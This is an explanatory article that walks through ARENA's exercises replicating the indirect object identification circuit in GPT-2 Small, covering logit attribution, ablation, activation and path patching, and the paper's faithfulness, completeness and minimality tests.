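# ARENA's indirect object identification exercises: replicating a circuit in GPT-2 Small

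## The task, the circuit and the plan of the notebook

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the machine-learning engineering behind AI safety research. In notebook 1.4.1, learners examine the internals of GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to find out how it completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

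*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of GPT-2 Small's components and the connections between them. Together these form a circuit, the part of a model's computation that carries out a particular behaviour. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn in training. At the time, Wang and colleagues knew of no larger end-to-end attempt to do this for a natural behaviour of a language model. They chose the task partly because a person can write down a short algorithm for it, which gives investigators something definite to look for.

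### The parts of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token includes any leading space, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens. At each token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Because layers only add, the final vector is a sum of contributions from identifiable components.

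GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has 12 heads that run independently, and their outputs are added together. The model therefore has 144 heads. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and "9.9" means layer 9, head 9.

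An attention head determines where to take information from and what to carry over. To determine where, it computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The match between the query at one position and the keys at that position and all earlier ones gives the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one. The head then transforms the residual stream at the positions it attends to and adds the weighted result at the position it attends from. Wang and colleagues write the matching operation as a QK matrix and the transformation as an OV matrix. The distinction matters here because the heads that produce the answer copy more or less any name they attend to, so whether the model outputs "Mary" or "John" depends on the attention pattern.

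A head can also attend to a position without using the word there. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the second "John" contains information that earlier heads have moved from elsewhere in the sentence, and a later head may read only that information.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream (layer norm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

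### Caches and hooks in TransformerLens

The exercises run on TransformerLens, a Python library that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote for this kind of experiment. They rely mainly on two of its functions, and TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces both. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a prompt and returns the logits and a cache of intermediate values, including attention patterns, head outputs and the residual stream at each layer.

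The second, `run_with_hooks`, lets the user edit those values while the model runs. A hook is a Python function attached to a named point in the model. The library computes the value at that point, passes it to the function, and continues the run with whatever the function returns. In the demo, a hook sets the value vectors of head 0.8 to zero, which raises the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) on one sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. The notebook's later experiments mostly combine the two functions, saving values from one run and putting them into another.

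If a hook function crashes partway through a run, the library may not remove it, and later runs will keep using it. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` clears all hooks and is the first thing to try when the numbers stop making sense.

Learners may also encounter a newer version of TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, release 3.0 deprecated `HookedTransformer`, the class that older demos use to load GPT-2 Small, in favour of `TransformerBridge`, though old code still runs throughout the 3.x releases. The TransformerLens migration guide lists `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` among the functions that need no change. However, TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows that the default names of hook points have changed, for example from `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` to `blocks.5.hook_out`, and that a compatibility mode makes the old names work again.

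### The task and its score

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a two-name sentence with the name that is not repeated. Four positions in the store example have labels: S1 and S2 are the first and second "John" (S for subject), IO is "Mary" (the indirect object), and END is the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next name.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They filled in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, which keeps the positions aligned between sentences. Each template has two versions, one with the subject first in the opening clause and one with the indirect object first. If the two versions were equally common, a rule such as "choose the second name" would fail half the time.

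The measure of success is the logit difference: the logit of the indirect object's name minus the logit of the subject's name, at END. A positive value means that the model gives the right name the higher probability. The reason for using it is in the softmax. Both names' probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, which cancels:

log p(IO) − log p(S) = logit(IO) − logit(S)

So the score depends only on the logits of the two names. This is convenient because the model also has to predict whether a name comes next at all, rather than a word like "the" or "her", and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out in the subtraction. In the example sentence from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while "John" has a logit of 15.35, for a difference of 2.74. "The" has a logit of 15.38, slightly higher than "John",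 but it doesn't affect the score.

The logit difference compares only two tokens. *Finding circuits in language models*, a page from arena-in-12-weeks, an outside study course based on ARENA's notebooks, points out that it therefore will not reveal whether a third token has the highest logit.

Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. The model scored IO above S in 99.3% of cases, and the mean probability of IO was 49%. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, so almost all of the remaining probability must go to other words. GPT-2 Small is close to perfect at choosing between the names but much less certain that a name comes next, and the circuit describes only how it chooses between them.

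A learner can get nearly the same average from eight prompts. Nanda's exploratory demo, which the notebook grew out of, uses four sentences and runs each one twice, swapping which of the two names is repeated. The average logit difference over the eight prompts is 3.552, and the individual differences range from 1.72 to 5.77. With "Dan" and "Sid", the difference is 1.72 when "Dan" is the right answer and 5.28 when "Sid" is. Averaging over both versions of a sentence cancels this kind of preference for one name. According to the demo, part of the preference comes from a bias term in the final layer norm, which raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" regardless of the sentence.

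Most mistakes at this stage involve tokens. If prompts differ in length, END falls at a different index in each, and code that takes the last column of logits will use the wrong position for the shorter prompts unless they are padded on the left. The demo avoids this by using prompts of equal length. It also puts a special start marker before each prompt, because the model treats its first token oddly, and this shifts every later position by one. With the marker, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" has 15 tokens. Counting from zero, S1 is at position 2, IO at 4, S2 at 10 and END at 14.

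### The algorithm and the 26 heads

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

It is not obvious how a transformer would do the second step. A head at END that attends to earlier names can't easily count them, because a weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns brings over the same information as a weight of 0.6 on one. The problem is easier at S2, where the model only has to check whether the current token has appeared before. Nanda reasons this way in his demo before running any experiment, then considers two ways the model might use the result. It could copy all the names to END and delete the repeated one there, probably in an MLP layer, or it could steer attention away from the repeated one.

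GPT-2 Small does the latter. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, some heads detect at S2 that "John" is a repeat. Others, at END, attend to S2 (with an average weight of 0.51) and pass that signal into the queries of a third group. Without the signal, the third group would attend to either name. With it, they attend mainly to "Mary" (with an average weight of 0.59) and copy it to the output. So "discarding" a name means that the last heads mostly don't attend to it, although it is still present at its original position.

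The full list in *Interpretability in the Wild* has 26 heads in seven classes, shown below. Some versions of the paper's abstract, including the one on the ICLR site, give the number of heads as 28.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | Attend to S1 and copy information about the subject's name one position forward |
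| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1; signal that the name is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1, with the help of the Previous Token Heads; supply the same signal by a second route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2; change the Name Movers' queries so that they attend less to the subject |
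| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and copy its name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to names and lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

Ten of these heads have no role in the three-step algorithm. The two negative heads push against the right answer, and the eight backup heads matter mainly after someone disables the Name Movers. Membership in the classes is also not always clear-cut. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because they also attend to other tokens. They also describe their choice of eight backup heads, with a cut-off at an effect of 2%, as arbitrary.

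The list contains only attention heads. The MLP layers stay switched on in all the circuit experiments, and they affect performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first, the mean logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average.

### What the notebook covers

Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists the IOI notebook as one of twelve exercise sets in ARENA's chapter on transformer interpretability. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, from the same outside study course, divides the notebook into five parts and a bonus. Learners start with the quicker and rougher methods of Nanda's demo, whereas the paper goes straight to path patching. *How ARENA course material gets made*, by the exercises' author, explains that the remaining exercises come from replicating the paper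 directly.

1. Model and task setup. Learners load GPT-2 Small, build the prompts and compute the logit difference. The corresponding result in the paper is the baseline of 3.56.
2. Logit attribution. This splits the logit difference into the amounts that each component writes straight to the output. It recovers the paper's finding that a handful of late heads act directly on the logits, with 9.6 and 9.9 prominent on the side of the right name and 10.7 and 11.10 against it.
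3. Activation patching. Learners copy internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the answer changes. The result is the route of the information: it stays at S2 in the early layers and moves to END around layers 7 and 8, which is where the paper places the S-Inhibition Heads.
4. Path patching. Here the change affects only what one component sends directly to a chosen receiver. The first exercise goes from a component to the final residual stream, the paper's test for Name Movers. The paper's next step back, to the heads that act on the Name Movers' queries, identifies the four S-Inhibition Heads.
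5. Full replication and minimal circuits. Learners remove everything outside the circuit and then test its members. The end product is the paper's bar chart of how much each of the 26 heads contributes, which is at least 1% of the original logit difference in every case.
6. Bonus on anomalies. This deals with the negative and backup heads, and so with the paper's oddest result: knocking out all three Name Movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

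## Finding the important heads: logit attribution, ablation and activation patching

In the second and third parts of the notebook, learners search for the heads that produce the answer. Nanda's TransformerLens demo does the same search on the eight prompts, which have an average logit difference of 3.55.

### How small a model could do it?

Before running any experiments, Nanda asks whether a one-layer, attention-only model could do the task. He is "pretty sure" it couldn't, because counting names at END is hard and first detecting the repeated name at S2 would require a second layer.

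This claim is too strong in general. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny attention-only models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contains a start marker, two names, one of those names again and a separator, and the model has to produce the other name. With six names there are only 60 sequences. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads in a single layer got every sequence right.

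Head 0 in that model attends about equally to the two opening names and adds both to the output. Head 1 puts about half of its attention on the repeated name, and its output lies closest to the right name minus the wrong one. When the model adds the two outputs, the wrong name cancels:

(IO + S) + (IO − S) = 2 × IO

The fit is only approximate, since head 1 also writes some of the sum. But the model can subtract the subject's name without counting mentions, partly because the repeated name always appears in the same slot. When Adhikari trained the model without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%.

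The toy result is weak evidence about how GPT-2 Small solves the task, because GPT-2 Small processes English sentences in which S2 can be almost anywhere and uses its heads for many other things. A second toy model, with two layers of one head each, is closer to Nanda's account. Its first layer gathers information at S2, and accuracy fell by nearly 100% when Adhikari removed that layer's output from the second layer's queries. Experiments are needed to determine which of these designs GPT-2 Small resembles.

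### Splitting the logit difference

The easiest place to start is the output. A name's logit is the dot product of the normalised final stream with that name's vector in the unembedding matrix, so the logit difference is a dot product with the difference of two such vectors. Because the stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can apply this to one component at a time:

contribution of c = (r_c / σ) · (u_IO − u_S)

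Here r_c is what component c writes at END, u_IO and u_S are the unembedding vectors of the two names, and σ is the number the final layer norm divides the residual stream by.

σ needs some care. It depends on the whole stream, so layer norm is not a linear operation and strictly speaking doesn't split into parts. The method gets round this by taking σ from the full run and using the same value for every component. On the demo's prompts σ lies between 16.4 and 19.6. Layer norm also subtracts a mean, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. TransformerLens folds the mean and the weights into the model's other matrices at loading time, and the bias cancels in the average.

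Before going further, the learner can check the formula by applying it to the complete final stream. It should return 3.552, the same figure as the logits give. If it doesn't, the code may be missing the layer norm scale or using one pair of names for all eight prompts. A code comment in arena-in-12-weeks warns that taking the "Mary" column for every row gives wrong scores, because the right name changes from prompt to prompt.

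The demo then applies the formula at three levels of detail. The coarsest is the logit lens, which scores the running total after each attention and MLP part, as if the model stopped there. The score stays near zero until layer 7. The attention part of layer 9 adds almost all of it, and the score falls after that.

Scoring each layer's output separately shows that only attention layers have a large direct effect on the score. Attention layer 9 raises it a lot, while attention layers 10 and 11 lower it. This is evidence against the idea that an MLP deletes the repeated name at END, because that MLP would also have a large direct effect.

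Heads 9.9 and 9.6 stand out for raising the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 for lowering it. Head 9.9 contributes 2.99. According to Nanda, 10.7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, which corresponds to a contribution of about −1.9. The attention patterns on the first prompt show that both helpful and harmful heads attend from END to "Mary", but they differ in what they output as a result.

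Direct logit attribution misses heads that affect the output only through later heads. Suppose a head in layer 8 writes a vector at END that encodes "the subject is the name at position 2". That vector has almost no component along u_IO − u_S, so the head scores about zero. But head 9.9's attention pattern depends on this information, and the method attributes the writing of "Mary" entirely to 9.9. Layers 0 to 6 can therefore do a lot of necessary computation even if the logit lens is flat up to layer 7.

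A large score can also mislead, because attribution still counts a head's output when a later head erases it. Janiak and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have written.

### Removing head 9.9

If head 9.9 contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, removing it should reduce the difference by 2.99, to 0.57. The demo tests this by ablating the head with a hook on `z`, the TransformerLens name for the head's weighted average of value vectors, just before the output weights. The hook sets `z` to zero for 9.9 only at END, since the prediction is about the head's direct effect on the logits.

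The demo's printed output shows a logit difference of 2.92 after the ablation. (The demo's prose gives 2.99, apparently a mix-up with the attribution figure.) The logit difference therefore falls by only 0.63, about a fifth of the head's direct contribution, and other components make up for the remaining 2.35 or so.

Layer norm could be part of the explanation. Removing a large vector shrinks the residual stream, which lowers σ and scales up everything that remains. The effect is small. The old σ is on average 1.04 times the new one, which would raise 0.57 to about 0.59.

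Repeating the head attribution on the ablated model shows where the rest comes from. Head 10.7 pushes much less strongly against the right answer, a change of about +1, and head 10.10 shifts towards the right answer by about 0.8. Together they account for around three quarters of the missing amount, and several other heads change slightly.

Nanda leaves the reason as an exercise. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later worked out much of it in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They studied 10.7 on ordinary text and found that its main role is to attend back to a word that earlier layers already predict will come next, and lower that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of a second "love". This behaviour, which they call copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. In the IOI task, the word it suppresses is the right answer. When 9.9 is ablated,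 the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from its logit.

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to this compensation, or self-repair, after the Name Movers are ablated. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The demo's experiment is different, but 10.7's share in it is similar, about 1 out of 2.35. Backup heads such as 10.10 work differently. The Name Movers' output normally makes these heads attend less to the name that the Name Movers are copying, so without that output they attend to it more and copy it themselves. The signal they respond to is less clear, because removing the "Mary" direction from the Name Movers' output made little difference to most of them.

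Ablation measures how well the rest of the model performs without a head. A learner who ranked heads by ablation alone would give head 9.9 a score of 0.63 and might overlook it, even though it is the strongest Name Mover in the model. Its attribution score of 2.99 better describes what it does in a normal run, but covers only its direct effect on the output.

Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. A head's average output may be far from zero, and later layers may depend on that average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for this task and replaced outputs with their averages instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

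The demo attaches the ablation hook with `add_hook`, which changes the model until something removes the hook. `run_with_cache` removes all hooks when it finishes, so a learner who calls it a second time, expecting the ablation to still be in place, gets the intact model.

### Patching one activation at a time

Attribution misses the heads that act through other heads. Activation patching can find them, because it changes a value inside the model and lets everything downstream respond. It takes three runs:

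1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and store its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value, and see how far the score moves.

The two prompts differ only at S2. The score is logit("Mary") − logit("John") in all three runs, although "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. In the demo, the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55. The averages are symmetric because the corrupted set consists of the same eight prompts with the members of each pair swapped but the answer labels unchanged.

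To make results comparable, the demo converts each patched score m into a fraction of the gap:

recovery = (m − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (m + 3.55) / 7.10

If a patch raises the score from −3.55 to 1.42, for example, recovery is 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.70. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. At 0.5 the model has no preference between the names. Recovery can fall below 0 if the patch lowers the score further, or exceed 1 if it raises the score past the clean one. As arena-in-12-weeks notes, the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because the denominator is small.

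*The IOI circuit & activation patching* says that "most bugs are swapped variables" and suggests strict names such as `clean_cache` and `corrupted_tokens`. Patching the corrupted cache into the corrupted run by mistake gives 0 everywhere, and patching the clean cache into the clean run gives 1 everywhere. If the learner swaps the answer labels along with the prompts, the corrupted average is +3.55 and the formula divides by zero.

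Misaligned tokens are harder to notice, because the code still runs without an error and draws a plausible-looking heatmap. If a name in one prompt splits into two tokens, every later token shifts by one position, and a patch at position 10 may replace the corrupted run's activation at a name with the clean run's activation at a comma.

### The sweep by layer and position

The first sweep patches the residual stream at each of the 15 positions at the start of each of the 12 layers, which takes 180 runs. In the early layers, only S2 matters, and patching it recovers nearly the whole score. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to END and stays there.

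The setup guarantees some of these results. Patching S2 before layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so recovery there is exactly 1. Tokens before S2 are the same in both prompts and can't be affected by later tokens, so patching them does nothing. A learner can use both facts to check the code. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda says the informative finding is that the information moves from S2 to END fairly sharply, without stopping at any position in between.

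Nanda points out that a high value in the heatmap shows where the information about the second subject is, not what the model computes from it. At least two mechanisms could produce the same heatmap. Early heads might detect at S2 that "John" is repeated, and heads in layers 7 and 8 might then move that result to END. Alternatively, the heads in layers 7 and 8 might move the name "John" itself to END, where later heads copy every name except that one.

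Patching the output of each attention or MLP layer, instead of the whole residual stream, shows which layers matter at each position. Early attention layers matter at S2, and attention layers 7, 8 and 9 matter at END. Layers 7 and 8 contributed almost nothing to the direct attribution, so their heads could be found by patching but not by attribution. The MLP layers matter little, except for MLP 0 at S2. Nanda's best guess is that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 Small, and that it matters at S2 because the input token differs there.

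### From layers to heads, and inside the heads

The next sweep patches the output of each of the 144 heads across all positions at once. It identifies the late heads already found through attribution, along with 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle of the model and 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 earlier on.

The S2 swap can change where a head attends or what content it reads there. To separate these effects, the demo patches only the attention pattern in one sweep and only the value vectors in another. The two effects add up to approximately the effect of patching the head's whole output, and for almost every important head, one is clearly larger than the other.

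| Group | Heads | Output matters at | What carries the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | Attention pattern |
| Middle | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Values |
| Late | 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attention pattern |

The middle heads attend from END to S2 almost equally in both runs, but the content at S2 differs, so their values matter rather than their attention patterns. The late heads attend to "Mary" in the clean run and to "John" in the corrupted one.

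The choice of prompts partly explains this split. The two prompts are identical up to S2, so every value vector before S2 is also identical, and patching it can't change anything. If a head reads only from the opening clause, as 9.9 does when it copies "Mary", patching can have an effect only through its attention pattern.

The attention patterns of the three early heads match their classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The demo's text once mislabels head 5.5 as "L5H0", but its code uses the correct head.

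A full sweep needs one run for every site, which takes little compute for GPT-2 Small but a lot for a large model or for single neurons. Nanda proposes an approximation, attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score. It estimates every patch at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. He reports that it works decently for head outputs and badly for whole residual streams.

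### Restoring and corrupting

All of these experiments restore a clean value in a corrupted run, which is known as denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and it can give different results. If the right answer requires both of two heads, restoring either one alone has no effect, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is sufficient by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting one has no effect.

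A successful denoising patch is therefore evidence that an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and a successful noising patch is evidence that it is necessary. Nanda considers evidence of sufficiency much stronger. The activation is sufficient only in a limited sense, though, because the corrupted run already contains everything the two prompts share. arena-in-12-weeks cautions that neither result is proof, since redundant components may compensate. For example, because of the self-repair around head 9.9, a learner who ran only noising experiments could easily underestimate the importance of a Name Mover.

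The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what a sweep can find. Swapping S2 doesn't test how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts. It also can't reveal the Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11, because they act at the word after S1, where the two runs have identical activations. Nanda suggests trying other corruptions, such as reversing the order of the names in the opening clause or putting a third name at S2.

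Even with a well-chosen corruption, activation patching identifies heads but doesn't show how they connect. The sweeps are consistent with head 8.6 changing where head 9.9 attends, but they would look much the same if 8.6 acted through another head in between.

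## Tracing connections and testing the circuit: path patching and group ablation

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to find out how heads connect. It changes only what one head, the sender, passes directly to a chosen receiver. Learners code it in the fourth part of the notebook and use group ablation in the fifth to test the whole circuit.

### Four runs for one connection

The method needs a second set of prompts, the ABC dataset, which pairs each IOI sentence with one that has the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the model has no repeated name to detect. *attribution_path_patch.py*, a script from a hackathon project that reuses the ARENA setup, builds 25 IOI prompts with a class called `IOIDataset` and converts them with `gen_flipped_prompts("ABB->XYZ, BAB->XYZ")`. The script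 leaves out the start marker, so every position is one lower than in Nanda's demo. The END position varies with the template.

Testing one connection then takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompts and cache the output of every head.
2. Do the same on the IOI prompts.
3. Run the IOI prompts again with every head frozen at its IOI output, except the sender, which takes its ABC output. Save the value that the receiver would compute from this input, for example its query.
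4. Run the IOI prompts once more with nothing frozen, replace only the receiver's query with the saved one, and measure the logit difference.

Without the freezing in step 3, the sender's new output would change the outputs of the heads between sender and receiver, and those changes would also reach the receiver. Step 4 leaves the later heads unfrozen because it measures how much the changed query affects the answer.

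Step 3 recomputes the MLPs and layer norms. An MLP can't move information between positions, so Wang and colleagues define a direct path between heads as one that may run through the residual stream and any MLPs, but not through another head. A "direct" connection may therefore include an MLP that transforms the signal on the way, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a connection through the residual stream alone.

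If the receiver is the final residual stream, as in the learners' first exercise, the logits from step 3 are already the result, so step 4 is unnecessary.

Path patching is a form of noising, so patching a head that helps the model lowers the logit difference, which can be confusing after the previous exercises. As a check, senders in the same layer as the receiver or a later one should have no effect. If the whole heatmap is zero, the freezing hook has probably overwritten the sender as well.

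### From the logits back to the first heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching the path from each head to the logits at END greatly reduced the logit difference for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Movers, and greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10. Path patching freezes the other heads, so they can't compensate for the patched head the way they did when the demo ablated 9.9.

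"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the Name Movers copy names in general. It took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, applied a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether that name was among the top five logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the two negative heads scored 98%.

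The next receivers are the Name Movers' queries. A head's behaviour can also change through its keys or values, but the Name Movers' values mostly copy the token, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The queries are computed at END, after the repeated name. Patching the paths into them from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, which is why the four are called S-Inhibition Heads.

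These heads could be passing on which name to avoid (a token signal) or where that name first stood (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences that kept one signal and reversed or randomised the other. The resulting logit differences roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the token variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing only the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −0.99. Lengthening the start of the sentence had no effect, so the signal probably encodes the distance between S1 and S2 rather than an absolute position.

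The S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2, so they must receive the position signal from heads that act there. Patching paths into their values at S2 identified four such heads: the Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9. The three "fuzzy" members, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, appeared only when paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' keys were patched. Patching paths into the Induction Heads' keys then identified the Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11. The ABC prompts can reveal these heads because those prompts also change the opening names.

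Wang and colleagues tested the early heads outside the task, on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. The usual role of Induction Heads is to predict that a sequence will repeat. How they also produce a position signal remains unexplained, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate it.

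### Mean ablation and the backup heads

To test a whole set of heads, the learner removes everything outside it. Wang and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the ABC prompts. The average preserves what the prompts have in common, such as that a head is outputting a name, but loses what varies, such as which name. They average within each template because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. The hackathon script's 25 prompts would leave fewer than two per template, so this exercise needs a larger dataset.

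An early version of the work averaged over IOI prompts instead. Knocking out the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads then had little effect, which made no sense if the model needed them. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still showed that a name was repeated, though not which one. Averaging over ABC prompts removes both pieces of information.

Each knockout applies to a head at one position. The 26 heads stay on only at the positions where they have a role, which account for 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A learner who leaves them on at every position is testing a larger circuit than the one in the paper.

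Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers while looking for copies of heads they might have missed. Knocking out all three Name Movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated the path patching to the logits with those heads still knocked out. Other heads now contributed much more, and head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference, raised it.

The eight heads labelled as backups don't all behave alike. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble ordinary Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively in that name's direction. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the model robust to missing heads, but they did not test this.

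### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Backup heads make it harder to show that a circuit is right, because a model can keep working through parts the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests. Let F(C) be the average logit difference with everything outside circuit C knocked out, and F(M) the average logit difference for the full model.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap is 0.46 and F(M) is 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This test is weak on its own, because a simpler 13-head circuit, without the backup heads, negative heads and fuzzy members, had a smaller gap of 0.1.

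Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one. The circuit passes the faithfulness test, but knocking out that route disables the circuit while the model still works through the other route.

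There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The full circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's own standard. The subsets the search found mix classes (one contains 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), so they don't point to any particular missing part. The 13-head circuit did about as badly as the full circuit in this search, and worse on random subsets and whole classes.

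Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

This is the formula under the paper's bar chart. The formula in the body of the paper compares removing v with removing K and does not give the chart's values. K is necessary because a head's substitutes can hide its effect. The table shows some of the paper's results, with the last column as a percentage of 3.56.

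| Head v | Other heads removed (K) | Logit difference without K | After also removing v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Name Movers, negative heads and other backups | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

All 26 heads reach at least 1%, but the bars don't rank the heads by importance. Each head has its own K, and 9.9 scores low partly because its backups are still on. The score is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show that removing 9.6 raised the logit difference. In the row for 9.9, K is empty, so 2.62 should be the score of the complete circuit, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10. Learners should expect to match the pattern of the bars more closely than their exact heights.

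The bar chart is the main result that learners reproduce. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, most of the coding for the exercises went into writing variants of path patching and combining them into one function that replicates the chart. Testing faithfulness takes little extra work, because the code that draws the chart can already run the circuit with everything else removed. Neither that account nor the outline in *The IOI circuit & activation patching* mentions the greedy completeness search, which the circuit failed, so a learner can finish the notebook without running it. The outline lists "Minimal Circuits" as stretch work.

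The definitions of completeness and minimality also have problems. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, by Arcuschin and a co-author, gives examples in which removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete. It also shows that a non-minimal circuit can become minimal when the investigator divides it into finer parts, although finer parts should make unnecessary pieces easier to find. Researchers still use the tests; *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to a different behaviour and reports no minimal set of heads. In that study, 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, and it took 189 to match and exceed the intact model.

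### Stricter tests of the same circuit

Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies the replacement shouldn't matter. He gave the circuit's paths the correct sentence and all other paths a sentence from the same template with random names. For each head, he separately specified what could reach the queries, keys and values.

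With every MLP allowed on the circuit's paths, the logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. In a stricter version, he kept only direct interactions between the circuit's heads and let the Name Movers' keys and values depend on the names only through the first MLP. The logit difference was then 0.83, or 22% of the original. The standard deviation was 2.13 in both cases, so the results varied widely between sentences.

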